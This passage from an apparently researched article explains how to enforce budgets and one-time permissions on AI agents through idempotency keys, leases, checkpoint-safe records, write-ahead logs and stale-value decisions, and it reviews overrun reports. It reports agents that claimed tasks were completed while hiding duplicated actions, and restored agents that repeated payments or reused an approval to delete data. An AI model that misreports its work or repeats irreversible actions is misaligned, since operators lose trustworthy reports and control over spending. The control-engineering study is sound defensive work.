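Waiting is therefore a good remedy when delays are short and have a known limit. Keys fell short of 100 percent because the agents sometimes misused them. None of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose original request had no key, 68 percent caused a duplicate, as did both retries for which the agent had made up a new key. Li therefore recommends that the software around the model keep one key for each intended action. The system could use the reservation's number as the key.

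A key works only if the seller supports it and remembers it for as long as a delayed copy of the request might arrive. A key also doesn't help if the agent restarts the task from the beginning, because the new requests will have new keys.

The record of spending needs similar protection. If the system settles a $6 lookup twice and subtracts $6 each time, a $10 balance falls to -$2. OpenAI's controller prevents this by deleting each reservation when it settles it, so a second attempt causes an error and leaves the total unchanged. Setting the balance to $4 instead of subtracting $6 would also be safe to repeat, but it could overwrite a deduction for another call.

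The agent's own report is a poor basis for correcting the record. In the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the trials with a duplicate. In 80 percent, it also named no action with an uncertain outcome.

### A slot that nobody gives back

A lost update can also make a limit too strict. Suppose a user may have three agent runs in progress at once. The system adds one to a count when a run starts and subtracts one when it ends. If a server loses power during a run, the subtraction never happens.

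| Event | Runs in progress | Stored count |
|---|---|---|
| Three runs start | 3 | 3 |
| Two end normally and the third loses power | 0 | 1 |
| Two new runs start | 2 | 3 |
| The user requests another run, and the system refuses | 2 | 3 |

After two more such failures, the count stays at three even though nothing is running. The user can't start any more runs until someone corrects the count.

UCON's formulas do not rule out a lost update, because they require a post-update only after the subject ends the use or the system revokes it. If the power fails during use, neither has happened, so the use formally remains in progress and the update is never required.

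The usual remedy is a lease, a slot that expires unless the run renews it. If a lease lasts five minutes and the run renews it every minute, a crashed run loses its slot within five minutes. In UCON's terms, the system revokes the use when the lease expires, and the post-update must follow.

A run that loses its network connection for six minutes may still be working after its lease has expired. If the system then gives its slot to another run, four runs are in progress. To prevent this, a run has to stop itself when it can't renew its lease. With a longer lease, fewer runs have to stop this way, but a crashed run's slot stays occupied for longer.

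The disconnected run can also cause a repeated update. The system subtracts one when the lease expires and again when the run reports that it has ended. The count is then one too low, so the system would admit a fourth run. Storing the names of the active runs instead of a count avoids this, because removing a name a second time has no effect.

Reservations of money should not simply expire as reservations of slots do, because a slot becomes free when the run stops but money paid to a seller stays spent. If a $6 reservation expired and the system returned the money to the balance while the purchase was still being processed, the agent could spend another $6. The system can safely return the money only if it has confirmed that the seller can no longer collect it. Otherwise, it should count the full $6 as spent when the reservation expires.

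### Checkpoints that bring a right back

Many agent systems can save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state, and return to it after an error. If the copy includes the balance, restoring it also restores money that the agent has already spent:

1. The system saves a checkpoint while the agent has $10.
2. The agent buys a $6 lookup, which leaves $4.
3. The program crashes, and the system restores the checkpoint. The balance is $10 again.
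4. The agent buys another $6 lookup. It has spent $12, and the record shows $4 left.

Every further restoration makes the same $10 available again. A call counter or a one-time approval comes back in the same way.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested restored agents with a simulated bank. The agent transferred $500 to Bob, who also ran a service that confirmed receipts. Bob's service returned a malformed response that crashed the agent, and the system restored a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent then paid Bob again. The second payment occurred in all ten trials with a restoration and in none of the ten without a checkpoint.

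The restored agent paid again because it still had the task and no memory of having done it. The bank's check for repeated reference numbers didn't catch the repeated payment because the agent made up a new number each time. The system must therefore store an idempotency key outside the checkpoint so that the key survives the restoration.

In another test, a manager's one-time approval let the agent delete one customer's data. An employee then restored the agent to its state just after the approval and told it to delete a different customer's data. A server that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again in both trials. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every second use. Bowers and colleagues made their ratifier responsible for tracking used approvals and rejecting repeats. An approval that named the customer would have stopped this deletion, but naming the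 recipient would not have stopped the agent from repeating a $500 transfer to the same person.

These were small tests with one language model and simulated services. But *ACRFence* also cites public reports of problems with the side effects of tool calls in twelve widely used agent frameworks, none of which guarantees that an action happens exactly once. The paper proposes logging irreversible actions and using a second language model to check whether a new request repeats an old one. This remedy has not been tested, and the second model could get the check wrong.

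The simpler part of the remedy is to keep balances, counters and lists of used rights where a restoration cannot change them. Returning the agent to a checkpoint then resets its memory but leaves the record of its spending intact. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing earlier steps from an agent's prompt does not undo a file change or a request to an outside service.

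A separate record must also link each repeated request to the original action. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval and authorizes a payment to one supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to compare another supplier. If the system checks only the restored state, it may request a second approval or also allow a payment to the second supplier. The link lets the system recognize the repeated approval request and reuse the existing approval. A list of past approvals alone does not show whether "approve purchase 42" repeats an earlier request or refers to a new purchase.

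Rights can also change while an agent recovers, for example when someone revokes them. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) compared two systems on 112 scripted actions based on outdated permission. The system that relied on its earlier check allowed all 112, while the one that checked the current permission before each sensitive action rejected them all and still let the agent recover in the 32 cases where it should. The changes tested included revoked and expired permissions but not a spent balance, for which the same check would need an accurate total.

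### How *Agent libOS* handles an uncertain outcome

A write-ahead record is a durable note of what a system is about to do. It cannot settle whether an outside service acted, but after a crash it shows which actions are in doubt. *Agent libOS* combines such a record with a reservation. Its budgets cover tokens, bytes and computing time rather than money. Applied to a $6 purchase, the procedure would be:

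1. In one database transaction, the system checks the agent's permissions, reserves the $6 and any one-time right, and records the intended purchase.
2. Just before sending the request, it checks again that the permissions and the destination are still valid.
3. It sends the request.
4. It records the outcome as completed, failed or unknown, and settles the reservation.

If the program crashes, the next step depends on how far it got:

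| State after the crash | What the system does |
|---|---|
| No record of an intended purchase | Nothing, since it never sent a request |
| A recorded purchase that certainly never started | Releases the $6 and the one-time right |
| A purchase that may have started | Marks the outcome as unknown, charges the full $6 unless it has a better measurement, and treats the one-time right as used |

The system does not treat a timeout, a missing answer or the end of a process as proof that nothing happened, and it never automatically repeats an uncertain request. If the provider offers a reliable receipt and the operator has set up a way to look it up, the system may use the receipt to determine what happened. Otherwise, a long-running task with an unknown outcome stops and waits for a person.

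After a restart, the system requests receipts before it clears old reservations of one-time rights. If a receipt shows that an action never started, the system can restore the right. If it cleared the old reservations first, it would already have discarded the reservation for that right.

Charging the maximum for calls that time out keeps the agent under its cap, but it can also make the system refuse calls that would have fit. Suppose calls usually cost five cents but can cost up to $4, and two of them time out. The system charges $8 for calls that probably cost ten cents. The $2 left under the cap does not cover another $4 reservation, so the agent can make no more calls. A lower output limit would reduce the overcharge by lowering the maximum cost of each call.

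The evaluation included crashes at six points in the procedure and kept a separate record of what the simulated provider received. In all six cases, the system sent the request at most once and left uncertain work for a person to handle. Restarting it again did not change the result. One further crash scenario also passed. In another test, the database held 100,000 past actions, and the system dealt with all 1,000 unfinished ones after a restart.

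There were also twelve longer tasks with a real language model, and some continued after a restart. In one group, the agent had to refund part of an order through a simulated customer portal, using an idempotency key. No request was sent twice in any of the twelve tasks.

The evaluation covered only six crash points and twelve tasks, and the providers were local programs built for the tests. It did not measure how much the procedure slows an agent down or how often it would leave a real agent with unusable money. *Agent libOS* does not claim that outside actions happen exactly once, and it cannot detect a provider that reports its actions falsely.

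### Stopping the run instead

OpenAI's controller permanently blocks the run whenever it can't confirm a cost. It keeps the reservation because a request may continue and cost money after the client stops waiting.

The code does not distinguish requests that may have started from those that certainly did not. If the connection fails before the provider receives anything, the run still ends, whereas *Agent libOS* would release the reservation. Ending the run is reasonable for a support ticket with a budget of two cents, since a new run costs little, but it would be a poor choice for a run that has spent $9 and is almost finished.

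The controller handles a missing answer safely but not its own crash, because it keeps the budget in the memory of one program. If that program crashes, the total, the reservation and the block disappear. A replacement would start with a new budget of two cents, although the provider might still charge for the lost request. Saving the total and each reservation to a database before sending the request would fix this.

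### Checking against the provider's records

Both systems can leave an amount reserved or charged that the agent never spent. To recover it, the operator has to compare the record with the provider's receipts or bill. A request without a receipt may still be on its way, so the operator has to wait until the provider can no longer act on it before treating the amount as unspent.

The provider's information may also be incomplete. Khan notes that if a client cancels an answer while the model is still writing it, the provider's final usage report may never arrive. The client then knows only part of the cost and has to check the bill later.

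OpenAI's cost reports show daily totals, which an operator can use to correct a balance but not to find out what happened to a particular request. Suppose the operator is certain of $40 of a day's spending, is unsure whether two $6 purchases went through, and gets a final bill of $46. The provider charged for one of the two, so the operator can return the other $6 to the budget. But the bill doesn't show which purchase went through, so if they were different orders, someone would still have to find out which one to place again.

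## How much harm a late count does

A bill that arrives the next day can correct a balance, but the agent may have kept spending all night. The harm depends on what the agent can do before the count is updated.

People who accept a delay in counting argue that it usually does little harm. If an agent makes five-cent calls one at a time, and the system records each call's cost as it ends, the agent can exceed its $10 cap by less than five cents. The delay also keeps the service fast, because no call waits for a reservation or a central record.

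People who favor updating the count before use argue that agents act quickly and can do irreversible damage. An agent can make hundreds of calls while its operator is asleep, and many copies can run at once. With a one-time right, a single late update is a complete failure, because it lets an agent with permission for one bank transfer make two.

### What a delay adds to the bill

Under the earlier bound for steady spending, agents that each spend $2 a minute can exceed their caps by the following amounts:

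| Delay before spending stops | One agent | Twenty agents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | $1 | $20 |
| 5 minutes | $10 | $200 |
| 1 hour | $120 | $2,400 |
| 8 hours | $960 | $19,200 |

An operator therefore needs to know how late a limit can take effect, but providers may not give a figure. OpenAI's project limits may take effect late, and the company does not specify whether the delay is seconds or hours. Its spending alerts do not stop requests. If an alert arrives at midnight and someone reads it at 8 a.m., the last row of the table applies.

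Khan describes similar account-level controls at other providers. Anthropic has spend limits for each workspace, and AWS can withdraw access to its Bedrock models once spending passes a threshold. Khan doesn't say how quickly either control takes effect. LiteLLM, a proxy that passes requests to many providers, can also enforce a budget for each access key.

| Control | What happens at the limit | Possible delay |
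|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project limit | Requests stop, though perhaps not at once | No figure given |
| OpenAI spending alert | Someone gets a warning and requests continue | Until that person acts |
| AWS budget action, as Khan describes it | AWS withdraws access to the service | No figure given |
| LiteLLM key budget, as Khan tested it | The proxy refuses the next request | Until the current call returns |

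The LiteLLM budget can overshoot in the same way as Cloudflare's limits. When a limit's delay is unknown, the operator can only leave a margin, which may be too small, or keep a separate count.

### Deciding on an old value

Security researchers call a stored value stale if it has changed since the system read it. Winsborough and co-authors consider staleness inevitable when the data, the decision and the enforcement are in different places. They propose four rules of varying strictness that limit unsafe decisions based on stale values.

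Krautsevich, Lazouski and colleagues brought the question to UCON in *Influence of Attribute Freshness on Decision Making in Usage Control* (2010). The same group also addressed it in *Risk-Aware Usage Decision Making in Highly Dynamic Systems* (2010), which starts from the observation that a fresh and trustworthy value is not always available. Lazouski's doctoral thesis, *Access and Usage Control in Grid* (2011), works out the method for grids, networks in which organizations lend each other computing power.

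The thesis distinguishes three ways in which a value becomes stale. All three can affect an agent's balance.

| Cause | Example from the thesis | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The system looks only now and then | It asks for a user's location once an hour | A gateway reads the balance once a minute |
| The value changes on its way | A network delays the answer | The balance is on another continent |
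| Some uses are still pending | A user's reputation changes only when her jobs end | Calls in progress have not yet been charged |

Sending every change to the system at once would remove the first cause, but not the second. Lazouski shows that decisions are certain to be correct only if every change is sent at once and its delivery and the decision take no time. Since no real system meets this condition, the thesis treats each decision as a bet and assigns a gain or loss to each outcome:

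| Decision | The rule is still satisfied | The rule is already violated |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the use | +20 | −100 |
| Refuse the use | −5 | +10 |

Let p be the probability that the rule is still satisfied. The expected results are:

- Allow: 20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100
- Refuse: −5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 15p

Allowing the use is better if 120p − 100 > 10 − 15p, which means p > 110/135, or about 0.81. A bigger loss from wrongly allowing the use would raise this threshold. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, p would have to be above about 0.998.

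To find p, the system needs a model of how the value changes. Lazouski uses a reputation score from 0 to 4, and the rule requires at least 3. Each job raises the score by one with probability 0.6 and otherwise lowers it by one, but the score can't go above 4 or below 0. A user's last recorded score is 4, but some of her jobs are still running.

1. With two jobs pending, her score will fall to 2 only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. So p is 0.84, and the system allows another job.
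2. With four jobs pending, p falls to 0.76, and the system refuses.

The recorded score is the same in both cases. Only the number of pending jobs has changed the decision.

The method also determines when to check a user's location again. In another example, a user moves between three places, one of which is forbidden. The system should read her location again when the probability that she has stayed out of the forbidden place falls to 0.81. With the thesis's figures, this happens after about one and a half expected moves, or roughly an hour and a half if she moves once an hour on average.

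That new reading may show that she is in a permitted place now, but not where she was in between. The strictest version of the method may even require the system to end her session, because she has probably broken the rule at some point. Balances are easier to handle because a new reading reflects all spending recorded since the last one, including any deductions the system missed.

Lazouski also assumes that someone else controls the value and that the system can neither influence nor block its changes. An operator who controls the agent's balance can instead reserve the maximum cost of every pending call, and then doesn't need a probability. Lazouski's method is more useful when the operator can't reserve these amounts, for example because several companies' systems spend from one account and report their spending later.

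### When a fresh reading is worth its price

Reading the balance again also has a cost, mostly in delay. Krautsevich, Lazouski and colleagues (2013), in *Cost-Effective Enforcement of Access and Usage Control Policies Under Uncertainties*, consider changes that a system may miss or receive late or corrupted. For a single decision, a simple comparison is enough. If the system would otherwise allow the use, a fresh reading is worthwhile when it costs less than the expected harm of skipping it:

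price of a reading < probability that the limit is already exhausted × harm if it is

Suppose a reading costs one cent, including the value of the time it takes, and there is a 5 percent chance that other agents have used up the limit since the last reading.

| Next action | Harm if the limit is exhausted | Expected harm without a reading | Read again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A five-cent model call | $0.05 | $0.0025 | No |
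| A $6 lookup | $6 | $0.30 | Yes |
| Deleting a customer's data | $50,000 | $2,500 | Yes |

For the model call, a fresh reading costs four times the average harm it would prevent. For the deletion, the expected harm is so large that the system should refuse to delete if it can't get one.

The first row is misleading for a fast agent, however. If the limit is already exhausted, a system relying on the old reading will wrongly allow every call until the next reading. An agent that makes 1,000 five-cent calls in that time would overspend by $50, and the expected harm is 5 percent of that, or $2.50. At this risk, the expected harm reaches the price of a reading by the fourth call. The system therefore has to account for everything the agent could do before the next reading, not just the next call.

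The inputs are also hard to obtain. Lazouski concedes that setting the gains and losses for every rule is very difficult, and that estimating how values change is hard in practice. Lazouski suggests using statistics on a user's past behaviour, or on similar users if the user is new, but an agent caught in a loop may behave quite differently from how it has before. Even with perfect estimates, the method gives the best result only on average, so a single run can still exceed its cap.

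### A retry loop with a two-cent cap

Khan compared late and early counts on an agent that keeps retrying a failed step. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and had a cap of $0.02, and Khan ran it 30 times under each of six arrangements. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are frameworks for building agents, and the callback is code that adds up the cost after every model call.

| Arrangement | What it counts | Runs over the cap |
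|---|---|---|
| LangGraph with a limit of 20 steps | Steps | 30 of 30 |
| CrewAI with a limit of 5 iterations | Steps | 30 of 30 |
| AutoGen with a limit of 4 turns | Steps | 30 of 30 |
| LangGraph with a cost callback | Dollars, after each call | 30 of 30 |
| LiteLLM with a key budget | Dollars, after each call | 30 of 30 |
| Khan's Rust package | Dollars, reserved before each call | 0 of 30 |

The clean split is weaker evidence than it looks because the temperature was zero, as in the test with three sub-agents, so the 30 runs of each arrangement were nearly identical. Khan advises treating each arrangement's runs as a single observation, and relies more on 160 other runs with two models at temperatures from 0 to 1. In those runs, advance reservation never exceeded the cap and never refused a call that would have fitted. Khan calls these runs independent, although some of them also used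 a temperature of zero.

The count of runs over the cap also doesn't show how far over they went. A second test used a cap of $0.0054, three cheaper models and ten runs for each combination. The table gives average spending as a percentage of the cap.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, step limit | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, step limit | 80% | 1,395% | No completed runs |
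| AutoGen, step limit | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| LangGraph, cost callback | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM, key budget | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation in Rust | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The step limits fail to cap spending because the number of steps has no fixed relation to the cost. AutoGen's four turns cost about a third of the cap with one model and nine times the cap with another. Updating the step count earlier would therefore not help. Khan acknowledges that the frameworks do not offer these settings as spending caps, but included them because operators use them that way.

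A step limit may also never apply. Llama sometimes wrote tool calls in an invalid format, and CrewAI's internal retries ran out before its iteration limit could take effect. None of its ten runs finished.

The two tools that count dollars after each call do much better, because they let through only the call that crosses the cap. In the worst case, with Claude, they overspent by 68 percent, or only about 0.37 cents. The same excess would be less than 0.04 percent of a $10 cap. Both tests used tiny caps, so one call took up a large part of the budget. This helps show the mechanism but exaggerates the harm that one late call does to an ordinary budget.

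Reservation can also do harm by stopping an agent too early. With Claude, the Rust version refused the first call, so it spent nothing and did no work. With the other two models, it stopped with at least two thirds of the budget unspent. Stopping early helps when an agent is stuck in a useless loop, but an agent that was about to finish would have needed the money.

### A catalogue of overruns

The 110 reports that Khan collected come from 21 agent projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Each project had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and either offered some budget setting or had a report about excessive cost. In the first round, a language model narrowed down about 950 search results, and Khan classified those that remained. Khan did the second round by hand.

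The resulting catalogue covers 2023 to April 2026. Of its entries, 63 are confirmed overruns that users reported, 28 are gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for budget features and five are borderline cases.

One user's loss of about $2,150 is the largest reported and dominates the catalogue's total. Another user lost $235 in four days because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept condensing its own context in a loop. At least ten similar reports about Claude Code appeared between August and December 2025. The largest single call in the catalogue used up to two million tokens and came from a component meant to observe the agent's work.

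Developers often repaired a fault within a day or two of the first report, but Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user lost money. This is to be expected in a collection of complaints, since a user whose limit worked has no reason to file one.

A second reader independently classified the entries as fixed faults, unfixed faults, maintainers' comments or feature requests. The two readers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Under these labels, 82 entries are faults. The count of 63 confirmed overruns comes from different categories, so the high agreement does not directly support it.

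Agreement on the causes was much weaker, with a kappa of 0.44. Many entries fit more than one cause. For example, a program that ignores a setting that should have stopped its retries has both a retry loop and a lost setting. Only two of the eight causes had reasonably reliable labels: costs that operators could not see properly (0.78) and images or other media that inflate the cost (0.65). The paper is also inconsistent, because it later says that it does not report agreement on causes.

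Khan gives no rate of overruns, and the data would not support one. The search selected projects partly because they had cost problems, and nobody knows how many agent runs had none. Commercial platforms that keep their fault reports private are missing. Entries rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agent projects and users was growing too.

As a partial check, Khan chose 20 popular agent projects without first searching for cost problems. Of 186 issues Khan read in full or in part, 63 seemed to qualify, and these came from 12 of the projects. The number of confirmed overruns is also 63, by coincidence. The check makes it less likely that the problem is confined to the original selection, but only one person classified these issues, and they still don't give a rate.

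### What an earlier update would have stopped

Khan argues that a dollar cap with a reservation before each call would have limited the cost of all eight causes. This is true only if every payment passes through the budget and the estimates are high enough, and some of the causes undermine one of these conditions.

| Cause | Entries | Effect of reserving before each call |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats a failing step | 27 | Stops the loop at the cap |
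| The operator cannot see costs properly | 22 | Helps if missing reports leave the full reservation in place |
| The context grows out of control | 13 | Refuses the oversized call |
| Stored data grows out of control | 13 | Helps only with costs charged to the budget |
| The framework has no working budget feature | 12 | None until someone adds a budget |
| Several sub-agents spend at once | 11 | Refuses the calls that no longer fit |
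| The software drops a provider setting | 6 | Uncertain, since the estimate may rely on that setting |
| Images or other media inflate the cost | 6 | Refuses the oversized call |

A dollar cap updated after each call would also have stopped the retry loops, though one call later than a cap updated earlier. For the largest group in the catalogue, then, updating earlier would have saved little more than the price of one call.

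Early updates make a real difference in two situations. The first is when a single call costs much more than the operator expects, as with runaway contexts and media. At $4 per million tokens, the two-million-token call would cost $8. If the agent had already spent $9 of its $10, a system that counts afterwards would allow the call, bringing the total to $17. The second is when several sub-agents spend at once. Together, the two situations account for roughly 30 of the 110 entries.

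The catalogue covers only costs and has no evidence on how often a late count lets an agent send an e-mail twice or reuse an approval. The case for counting first is strongest for these actions, because going even slightly over the limit can cause the full harm.

The user who lost $235 in four days had an agent that was spending about $2.45 an hour. With a $10 cap and a count that ran an hour late, the agent would have stopped at around $12.45 rather than $235.
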